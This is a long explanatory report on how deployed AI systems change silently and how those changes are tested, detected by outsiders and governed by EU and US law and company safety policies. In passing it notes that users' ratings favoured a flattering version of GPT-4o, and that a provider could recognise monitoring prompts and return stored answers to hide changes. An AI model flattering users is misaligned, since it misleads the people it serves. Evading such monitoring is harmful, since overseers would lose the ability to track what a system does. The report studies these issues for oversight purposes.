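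That stricter rule needs no correction for the number of measures. A harmful update is approved only if it passes on the measure it harms, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other measures there are. But a harmless update also has to pass on every measure. With 80% power on each of ten independent measures, it would do so only 11% of the time. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, which describes the decision rules of the music service Spotify. They find that engineers can leave the significance level alone but must raise the power. For a harmless update to the coding assistant to have an 80% chance of passing all ten measures, the test would need about 98% power on each, which takes about 1,500 paired tasks per measure instead of 700.

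Trying many versions of an edit requires a correction for the number of versions tested. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates, each at the 5% level, and at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A team that tries 100 wordings of a prompt could instead choose its favourite on one set of tasks and test only that one on a fresh set.

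The evidence for this procedure comes mostly from simulations. In its one trial on real data, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits. The final test had only 35 to 37 images of each digit, so even candidates with higher average accuracy than the old network failed in all five runs. The procedure kept the old network every time, which was safe but gave up the improvement.

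### How approved updates add up to a decline

Suppose a provider updates its assistant every month and allows each new version's success rate to be at most one percentage point lower than the last. Twelve updates can take the rate from 80% to 68% without any of them breaking that limit. A loss that large would be unusual, because a version that was a full point worse would seldom pass a good test. But versions that were half a point worse would routinely pass a large test, and twelve of those losses add up to six points.

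Medical statisticians call this *bio-creep*. If drug B is not much worse than drug A, and drug C is not much worse than drug B, C may still be much less effective than A. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin partly on the trials that compared the first drug with a placebo.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for diagnostic software. To be approved, a new version had to be no more than 5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and better on at least one of them. In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each proposal looked like a reasonable trade, but every two versions lowered both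 measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then switched between worsening and improving every ten rounds.

| Approval rule | Final sensitivity, steadily worse proposals | Final sensitivity, proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never change the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
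| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Only the last rule did well in both simulations. Comparing only with the latest version let through about nine updates in the first simulation, and sensitivity fell by 7 points. Comparing only with the original prevented that decline but did badly in the second simulation, because a much-improved version could lose most of its gains and still match the original.

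Under that rule, a new version is tested against the approved versions from oldest to newest and is rejected as soon as it fails against one of them. Feng and colleagues also limit how many bad approvals can build up. Each proposal uses part of an error allowance, which the manufacturer recovers after a set number of rounds. With their settings, the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds stays below 0.2. A second rule, which gives the manufacturer more allowance for proving an improvement, produced similar results in both simulations.

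The strict rule slows down good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the current version, specificity eventually reached about 80% under all the approval rules. Along the way, it averaged 75.3% under the strict rule and 77.0% when the manufacturer compared proposals only with the latest version.

The rules also assume a stable population, which is a more serious limit. When Feng and colleagues made the ranking of versions change over time, the strict rule averaged about 69%, compared with 71% for keeping the original version. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data distribution stays the same. What people ask a chatbot changes constantly, so a provider could use the rule as a sensible precaution but could not rely on its stated error rate.

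The FDA advises comparing each new version of a device with both the previous version and the original, which is a simpler form of the same protection. But a device that improves from 80% to 90% could then slip back one point at a time and pass both comparisons until it was close to 80% again. Zhang and colleagues suggest a cumulative budget as another option, such as a total loss of no more than 3 points over a year. Either way, the provider has to keep the old prompts, settings and model versions, or at least their recorded answers to the same tasks.

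### What live testing adds and misses

Test tasks cover only the situations their writers thought of. In a *shadow deployment*, the new version answers real requests but only engineers see the answers, so there is no risk to users. But engineers cannot learn how users would have replied or what would have gone wrong later in the conversation.

In a staged rollout, a small share of users get the new version first, which limits the damage if it is faulty. A soak period gives slow faults time to appear, and the rule of three gives a rough estimate of how long it should last. Suppose a service with 10 million requests a day sends 1% of them to a new version that fails once in 100,000 requests. The new version must handle about 300,000 requests, which takes three days, for a 95% chance of at least one failure. If the company learns of failures only through complaints, and one affected user in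 a thousand complains, the wait for a 95% chance of at least one complaint is more than eight years.

An A/B test adds random assignment, so that a busy weekend or an unrelated outage affects both groups alike. Spotify sorts what it measures in these tests into four types:

- **Success metrics** are those the change should improve, such as minutes of music played.
- **Guardrail metrics** must pass a non-inferiority test. If the change promotes music, podcast listening might be one.
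- **Deterioration metrics** raise an alarm if they get significantly worse. They include all the success and guardrail metrics, and others such as the share of users whose app crashes.
- **Quality metrics** show whether the experiment itself worked. If Spotify assigns half its users to each version but finds data for far more of one group, something has distorted the comparison.

Schultzberg and colleagues want the company to decide before a test which combination of results leads to a release. Without such a rule, a team that likes its new feature can emphasise whichever numbers went up. Engineers who check an A/B test every day and stop when it looks good also increase the risk of a false result, unless they use a method designed for repeated checks. These methods need more evidence, and one of them roughly doubled the threshold in Kotawala's analysis.

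Even a perfectly run A/B test measures only what the company records. Users' ratings favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o, and harm will not lower a satisfaction score if users enjoy it, never notice it or suffer it only months later. Harm to other people, such as the victim of a scam message that the chatbot helped to write, does not appear in user data, so the company still needs offline tests for it, however large the rollout.

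### Regression suites for language models

Several recent frameworks combine these methods for companies that build products on language models. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) is the closest to a drug maker's procedures. Zhou sorts risks into six categories, from factual errors to deliberate misuse, and assigns tests to each. The company also keeps a frozen regression suite of the most valuable cases and past failures, and reruns it whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval method or a large part of the documents changes. A new answer may be worded differently from the old one, but it must not contain a new error or a weaker refusal. After a small prompt edit, the company can run a shorter set of tests.

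Zhou illustrates the framework with an assistant for clinical research software but acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations. It also sets no pass marks, and its list of triggers leaves out sampling settings and classifier thresholds.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, propose recording past equipment faults in chemical and other process plants and replaying them at every model update. A separate program checks whether each recovery plan the model suggests would be safe. This avoids much of the difficulty of grading free text, because a simulation can show whether a valve setting keeps the plant within its limits. They provide two simulated plants for others to use but report no performance figures.

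Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tried their framework on a small scale in *Test Before You Deploy*. Under the framework, a company writes "production contracts", such as a requirement that all JSON output be valid, groups its tests by risk, and blocks any update that breaks a contract. They ran 25 prompts three to five times each on seven Claude models. Database and login code stayed stable across versions, but JSON tasks often broke. An overall average could have hidden this difference. In one case, a function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suggest an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause, but with so few runs it could easily be chance. They set their pass marks by intuition and describe finding better ones as an open problem.

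Two other frameworks have somewhat more supporting evidence. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes 38 runs of an automatic release check over four weeks. The check approved 36 and marked two for rollback. It also found cases of invented product features and lost context that conventional software tests had missed. These counts don't show how many of the 36 approvals were mistaken.

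*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) used the more informative method of planting faults, with 60 support tickets from each of two datasets. Removing key safety rules lowered the share of answers that complied with policy by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the system failed the release check both times. This shows some assay sensitivity, though almost any test would catch a drop that large. A subtler fault lowered compliance by 8 points on one dataset and 2 on the other, and the system also failed the check. But 2 points is little more than one ticket in 60, so a check this strict would probably reject many harmless changes too.

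Test suites often use another language model to grade the answers, and that model can also change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested whether five version updates to essay-grading models left their agreement scores equivalent. It did not show equivalence for any of them, and agreement had clearly changed in four, rising after some updates and falling after others. A company that updates its grader and its chatbot in the same month could mistake a change in grading for a change in quality, so it should grade the old and new answers with the same version of the grader.

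There is still little research on this problem. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and similar systems. They classed 105 as mainly about how the systems behave, and only 14 as mainly about whether test results stay valid over time.

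## Can outsiders tell that a deployed system has changed?

Customers, researchers and regulators can usually see only a deployed system's answers, which vary even when nobody has changed the system. To detect a change, they have to measure this ordinary variation and then look for differences that exceed it.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

In the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users believed that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

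The study's measures did not support the broad conclusion, drawn in some headlines, that GPT-4 had declined. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that the first version of the study tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The critics added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that neither was checking for divisors.

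Chen and colleagues later switched to an equal mix of primes and composites, which produced the figures of 84% and 51%. These results are compatible with the critics' results. The critics chose composites with no factor below 30, whereas the revised study drew them at random, so many were even numbers that a model can easily identify as composite.

Formatting explained most of the fall in working code. The June version put marks around its programs that display them neatly in a chat window but stop them from running. Without those marks, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. A business that ran the output directly would still have seen its software break, so the critics accepted the study as a warning about changes in behaviour, but not as evidence of lost ability. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult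 to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

The study is weak evidence about silent changes, because OpenAI openly offered the two versions under different dates. But one of its checks is useful for detecting silent changes. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of opinion questions changed between March and June. Two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% of the questions for March and 7.0% for June, so chance alone could not explain the change.

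### How log-probability tracking works

Running a benchmark every day is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They developed a much cheaper method called *log-probability tracking*, which works with services that return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer.

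The observer sends a very short prompt, the letter "x", and asks for a one-token reply. The observer ignores the reply itself and records the probabilities that the service returns for the most likely first tokens, usually between 5 and 20. The service gives these as natural logarithms, so a probability of 50% appears as −0.69 and a certainty as 0. Because the numbers fluctuate, the observer repeats the request, perhaps ten times, and averages the values for each token. Later the observer collects another ten replies and compares the averages, as in this invented example.

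| First token | Average, first ten replies | Average, second ten replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
| Hi | −1.20 | −1.10 | 0.10 |
| It | −3.00 | −3.26 | 0.26 |

The mean of the three differences is 0.16. The observer uses a *permutation test* to check whether chance could produce a difference this large. If the system has not changed, it should not matter which replies came first. A program therefore splits all 20 replies at random into two groups of ten, recalculates the mean difference, and repeats this many times. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits give 0.16 or more, the p-value is 0.008, and the observer concludes that something has changed.

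Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. They trained some copies a little further, removed some of the weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They compared the method with two others, a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and Model Equality Testing, which compares longer replies to 25 prompts. They measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The costs below are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

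| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is very large. The accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is less certain, because the two 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944).

All 290 copies had altered weights, so these results do not show how well the method detects configuration changes. It should detect an edited system prompt, since any instructions before the "x" affect the probabilities, but not a new temperature, because it uses the probabilities at a temperature of 1 whatever the service's setting. It would also miss a changed classifier threshold, because a single letter's score is far from the threshold. To discover that a provider had raised a threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, an outsider would have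 to keep sending requests that score between those values, without being able to see the scores.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints (each one provider's connection to one model) every hour for more than four months. At the usual 5% significance level, hourly tests would raise about 440 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. To avoid this, the researchers counted a change only if the mean difference between one day's replies and the next day's was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

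They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. So a hosting company's customer cannot assume that a model stays the same just because its weights are public. The raw count exaggerates the contrast with closed models, since most of the endpoints belonged to companies that host open ones. Per year of observation, though, the other seven providers still had about four times as many suspected changes (34 in a combined 31.5 years) as OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure (3 in a combined 11.3 years).

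Nobody has confirmed most of these changes. When the researchers wrote to some of the companies about the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Detecting a change does not show what caused it or whether it left anyone worse off. New chips, a compressed model and a security fix can all shift the probabilities. The method is best used as a cheap first check. If it detects a change, the observer can run a larger test of the behaviour that matters, such as refusals or the accuracy of medical answers.

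Whether outsiders can detect a change also depends on what the provider returns. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, supplied token probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token checks there. A provider trying to hide a change could also recognise the one-letter prompt used in these checks and return stored probabilities. Observers could vary their prompts to prevent this, but the checks would cost more.

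### Methods that need only the answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for probabilities. Their method, B3IT, uses prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the answer. At temperature zero, a slight change to the model doesn't change most answers. With a tied prompt, however, tiny fluctuations determine which word appears, so repeated requests return both. A slight change to the model can break the tie, and repeated requests then return only one of the words.

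To find tied prompts, the observer sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The observer then sends five of these 50 times each to establish the normal mix of answers, and three times each at every later check. If both words used to be equally common, three identical replies to one prompt would be weak evidence of a change, because they occur by chance one time in four. Three identical replies to each of the five prompts would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

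On a larger version of the earlier benchmark, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The closest rival that used only text cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. In a 23-day trial on 53 live endpoints, B3IT found eight lasting changes. According to Together AI's public changelog, one of them happened because the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

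The live trial covered mostly inexpensive models, and B3IT is harder to use on the leading ones. The observer has to see the first word the model writes, and cannot if the provider hides the model's reasoning. The method also works best at temperature zero, which customers cannot set for GPT-6 Astra.

Observers can compare more of each answer if they send more requests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests at each check. In controlled tests, it detected a new model, a compressed model and different serving software at the first check after the change, but it needed 18 checks to detect a fall in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

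In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but the model itself was not new. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model in November 2025 raised an alarm. The system may have been changing constantly, or requests may have been going to different kinds of equipment, which would leave no single baseline for comparison.

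Some outsiders only want to know whether a provider has secretly substituted a cheaper model, but hidden system prompts make this hard to tell. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to five models without changing the weights. Two text-based tests wrongly reported a substituted model in 67% and 53% of cases. The researchers' own test, which checks which of several equivalent tools a model prefers, did so in 7%. But a customer who cares about behaviour would want to know about a new system prompt, so many of these false alarms would be useful to them, and a test that ignores prompts would miss the change.

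A provider could also use a different model for only some requests, perhaps when its servers are busy. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this. The test first adjusts for anything that shifts all the answers together, such as a different temperature, and then counts the individual answers that the advertised model would still be very unlikely to give.

### When the website changes and the API does not

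Researchers have mostly tried these methods on APIs, but the public mostly uses websites and apps. In the study *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Grok 4 rated pseudo-science on a scale from 0 to 100. Its mean rating on the website more than doubled within two weeks in autumn 2025 but stayed low on the API, so someone monitoring only the API would have missed the change.

A general science test on the website might have missed the change too. The researchers also asked about an accepted account of natural selection and a refuted theory of inheritance, and the models rated both sensibly throughout. On 7 November, between the two rounds of testing, Elon Musk reposted a message citing sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts, so a prompt edit is the most likely cause of the change.

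By February 2026, the gap between website and API had reversed. The newer Grok 4.1 Fast gave a mean rating of 75.0 through the API and 5.5 on the website, where 13 of 15 runs returned zero. The researchers suspect a malfunction, partly because one reply gave 40 and then added 0. Other companies' products also gave different ratings through the API and on the website. In November, GPT-4.1 gave the passage a mean of 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website. In February, Gemini 3 Pro gave it 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the website.

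These figures come from one topic and four rounds of testing. The researchers set the API's temperature to zero but used the websites as ordinary visitors do, so different sampling settings may explain some of the gaps. But a constant difference in settings would not explain why the website's ratings changed within two weeks.

### Linking an answer to a safety evaluation

Outsiders would have less need to detect changes if providers' records showed which system was running and how it had performed in tests. Abraham and Bucknall assessed the public documents, terms and APIs of nine companies that offer their own models, using 29 questions on topics including version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. The companies earned 44% of the possible points on average, and individual scores ranged from 22% for Meta to 63% for Cohere.

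Seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact snapshot it evaluated. Abraham and Bucknall consider this a partial success, because some of Anthropic's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to link an API response to a published evaluation of the system that produced it.

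OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but API customers request dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. A hospital that uses the dated version cannot tell which results apply to it. Chatbot users have even less information, because none of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was running.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so another rater might have reached different totals. The totals also depend on how many points each question carries. The finding that no company provides the link is more robust, because the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples. It applies only to public information, and the companies may keep better records internally. Abraham and Bucknall treat a low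 score as a lack of evidence for outsiders, not as a sign of misconduct. They also propose triggers for compulsory disclosure.

### What a content hash can prove

Software companies already have a partial solution called a *content hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and for practical purposes any change to the file gives a different one. According to Red Hat's *Image IDs*, which covers packaged software, a given code always refers to exactly the same content.

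The hosting company Replicate identifies versions of AI models by code. An example in its API documentation shows a customer requesting a model by a 64-character code. Replicate's *Model versions* explains that when a model's author retrains it, fixes a bug or updates supporting software, the result is a new version, and customers can keep using the old one. Abraham and Bucknall, whose survey included seven hosting companies, found nothing equivalent at the other 15 companies they examined.

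A hash covers only the files that go into it. If a package contains a model's weights and the software that runs them, changing either one produces a new hash. The hash stays the same if the provider changes a router, a safety classifier or a threshold outside the package, or moves the model to different chips. A hash also doesn't show how large a change was, because a corrected comma and a retrained model both produce a new hash unrelated to the old one.

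Customers also have to trust the provider to run the version it names. They cannot see which files a distant server has loaded, and they can calculate a hash only for files they have a copy of. Cryptographers have developed proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. According to Chauvin and colleagues, generating such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights takes several minutes, which is far too slow for a chatbot. A technique called TOPLOC is faster but still needs the provider to cooperate.

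A provider could publish a hash of its whole configuration without revealing any secrets. It would put the system prompt, classifier versions, thresholds and some random characters into one file, and publish a new hash after every edit. Customers would then know that something had changed, and an auditor with access to the file could later confirm that the provider had not rewritten its records. Without the random characters, someone who knew the rest of the file could try every likely threshold until the hash matched.

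### Terms of service that restrict testing

Some providers' terms limit the tests that outsiders may run. In its terms of use, Cohere (2022) told customers not to access the service "for purposes of monitoring availability, performance or functionality", and Cohere (2025) used nearly the same words in its API agreement. Taken literally, this forbids customers from regularly checking that the model still behaves as it did when they tested it. Cohere's July 2026 terms prohibit using the service for benchmarking or competitive analysis (Cohere, 2026). Cohere's *Usage Policy* allows limited research exceptions to its own rules, but the ban on benchmarking is in a separate document.

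Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions at six of the nine companies. Cohere had the highest percentage in their survey and the most explicit ban, so a company can publish a great deal about its systems and still prevent customers from checking what it publishes. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses about competing products, which may or may not cover an independent test. Companies have some reason for these clauses, since a rival could train its own model on their models' answers. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

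Academic researchers have monitored hundreds of endpoints despite the restrictions, and in one case wrote to the providers about the results. A business that depends on a model has more to lose than they do if the provider closes its account. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest, perhaps on condition that testers explain their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial aim. A hospital supplier that monitors a model to protect its own product might not meet the last condition, even though it may be the first to notice when the model's answers change.

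## What do AI laws and company policies require when a deployed system changes?

Customers and researchers often cannot tell that a system has changed, but a law could require the provider to inform them, or at least a regulator. Legislators wrote most current rules with new models in mind. Some of these rules also impose a duty when a provider edits a system prompt, loosens a safety classifier or changes a default setting, but usually only if the provider itself judges the effect to be large enough.

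### High-risk systems in the EU

The European Union's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets requirements such as those on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. It must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. *Article 3*, on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition covers changes to any part of the system, so editing a prompt can qualify as well as retraining a model.

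CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, gives the example of a personnel department that lowers the cut-off for its shortlist on the vendor's settings page. This changes no code or training data, but it may change the risks. If the vendor's assessment covered cut-offs from 60 to 80, a move from 70 to 65 is a planned change and needs no new assessment. A move to 40 is unplanned, and it is a substantial modification if it affects, say, the system's accuracy for different groups. In that case, the employer would become the system's legal provider and have to do the new assessment itself.

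It is unclear how likely a change must be to affect compliance before it counts. The definition covers a change if compliance "is affected", but *Recital 128* refers to any change that "may affect" compliance. Recitals are not binding, but they guide interpretation, so a cautious company would follow the broader wording. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines. CERRE suggests that the guidelines list the kinds of change that can matter, including system prompts that unlock new capabilities, reconfigured filters and altered safety thresholds.

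Under *Article 43* of the Act, the provider carries out the new assessment itself, without an outside body, for hiring and most of the other sensitive uses the Act lists. EU product guidance also reduces the work by letting a company reuse old tests for anything the modification did not touch.

### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment are not substantial modifications. The United States has similar predetermined change control plans for medical devices, but the FDA has to authorise them. The vendor of a hiring tool writes its own plan and judges its own compliance, so it has a reason to describe the permitted changes broadly.

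The exemption covers only systems that adapt automatically. A vendor that changes a threshold by hand can instead rely on the general definition, which already excludes any change the vendor foresaw.

A planned change to one system can still cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hospital that uses one vendor's software to score patients' risk before surgery and another's to raise alarms on the ward. The alarm software sets tighter thresholds for patients with high scores. If the first vendor recalibrates its scores as planned, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm software. Probably neither system has undergone a substantial modification.

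An A/B test of an updated high-risk system could count as either research or the deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment and the modification is substantial, the provider needs the new assessment before the test, even though the test may be its best way to find out what the change does. The Act separately allows testing of high-risk systems in real conditions, but it requires a registered plan and the informed consent of the people involved.

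### What applies now

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on sale by then are exempt unless they undergo "significant changes in their designs", but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. The original Act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The vendor of an old hiring tool can therefore avoid the rules by leaving the tool unchanged, so it has a reason not to fix faults if the repair would count as a significant change.

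The same regulation added a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. Nobody may put on the EU market an AI system that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers general image generators that foreseeably produce such material and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which can include prompt guardrails and content filters. A company that switched off a filter could therefore face a penalty whether or not the change counted as a substantial modification.

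The ban on providers may leave a gap, because it applies when they place a system on the market or put it into service, and the Act defines placing on the market as *first* making the system available. A company that loosened its filter a year later might argue that it had complied at launch. That defence would be risky, because the safeguards also have to correct misuse that people observe or report.

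### A test based on computing power

A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, and it has no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. A recruiter that builds a screening tool on top of one becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the chatbot company then loosens a classifier or replaces the model, the recruiter's tool may change without the recruiter doing anything. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and help the recruiter needs, so the recruiter can ask for notice of changes in that agreement. But CERRE finds that the Act gives little guidance on how companies in such a chain should notify one another.

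The Act has separate duties for providers of *general-purpose models*, which include the large language models behind chatbots. The Commission's 2025 guidelines cover when another company that adapts such a model also becomes a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Changing a system prompt or threshold involves no training, so it cannot meet this test.

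*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, points out that the guidelines describe the one-third figure as only indicative. Their underlying question is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which can happen with little computing power. The Commission's FAQ makes the figure sound more decisive. A company that strips the safeguards from a powerful model using little computing power would be unwise to assume that it has no duties.

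The one-third test does not apply to the original developer. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the developer does to a model after the main training run is part of that model's life cycle, so OpenAI could retrain GPT-6 extensively without having to treat it as a new model. But the developer's existing duties continue. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing *systemic risk*, the guidelines require developers to assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life.

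### The Code of Practice

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company sends the Commission's AI Office a *Model Report* that includes the system prompt and explains why the company considers the model's systemic risks acceptable.

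The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The code's examples include further training, access to more tools, more computing power at the time of use, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

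This rule comes closer than any other current rule to covering configuration. A higher default reasoning effort could trigger it, because the model would use more computing power per answer. Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's answers would not, because a drop in coding quality is not a systemic risk.

The relaxed biology classifier that Anthropic introduced for Fable 5 in August 2026 is a harder case. If Anthropic's explanation to the AI Office relied on the old classifier, the change could have undermined that explanation. Anthropic could reply that the new classifier still catches harmful requests, but the company has published no miss rate. It may have given one to the AI Office, but the office must keep such information confidential, so an updated report would not necessarily help customers or outside researchers.

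### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define a substantial modification, so each company decides for itself what counts. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they make that decision. Because the law refers to a modified *model*, a company could reasonably decide that a prompt edit never counts.

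Another part of the law may protect better against weakened safeguards. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, according to the text reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If a framework promises that a classifier will screen every request for help with biological weapons, a company that switches the classifier off may break the law even though the model is unchanged. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A vague promise, such as "appropriate safeguards", would be much harder to enforce.

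New York's RAISE Act will have similar effects from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law closely. The amended act gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A developer would therefore have to report a disaster quickly, but might not have told the state beforehand about a loosened classifier that contributed to it.

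### Proposals in Congress

No federal law sets a comparable duty. Three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Such a requirement would not apply if the company loosened a classifier a month later, unless the weakened system counted as a new release.

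The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see a safeguard change as it happened. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, even if no one had classified an earlier edit as a modification. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the third proposal, would set no binding federal safety standards.

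### What the companies promise

Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and METR found that nine of them specified when or how often to evaluate a model. Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI did not. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models, but promising to have safeguards does not commit a company to reassessing the system when those safeguards change.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the clearest rule on this point. It covers significant changes in the deployment conditions of an existing model that mean the earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. The examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant features. A much looser biology classifier would seem to qualify too, although OpenAI decides whether the old report still applies. The framework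 also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly discloses that it has done so.

Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0, calls for another risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Weakening a safeguard meets neither condition. But where the company has written a *safety case*, a documented argument that a deployment is safe enough, an internal body reviews material updates to it. Loosening a classifier could require such an update if the safety case depended on that classifier.

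Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which METR compared, also focused on capability. It required a full assessment when a model had become notably more capable or when six months of improvements had accumulated. Loosening a classifier would not have met either condition, although Anthropic still had to maintain the safeguards that the model's capabilities called for. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version based on regular Risk Reports. In one of these reports, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on its contractors' platforms for eleven months. Periodic reports can reveal a lapse that nobody recognised as a change, but possibly long after it began.

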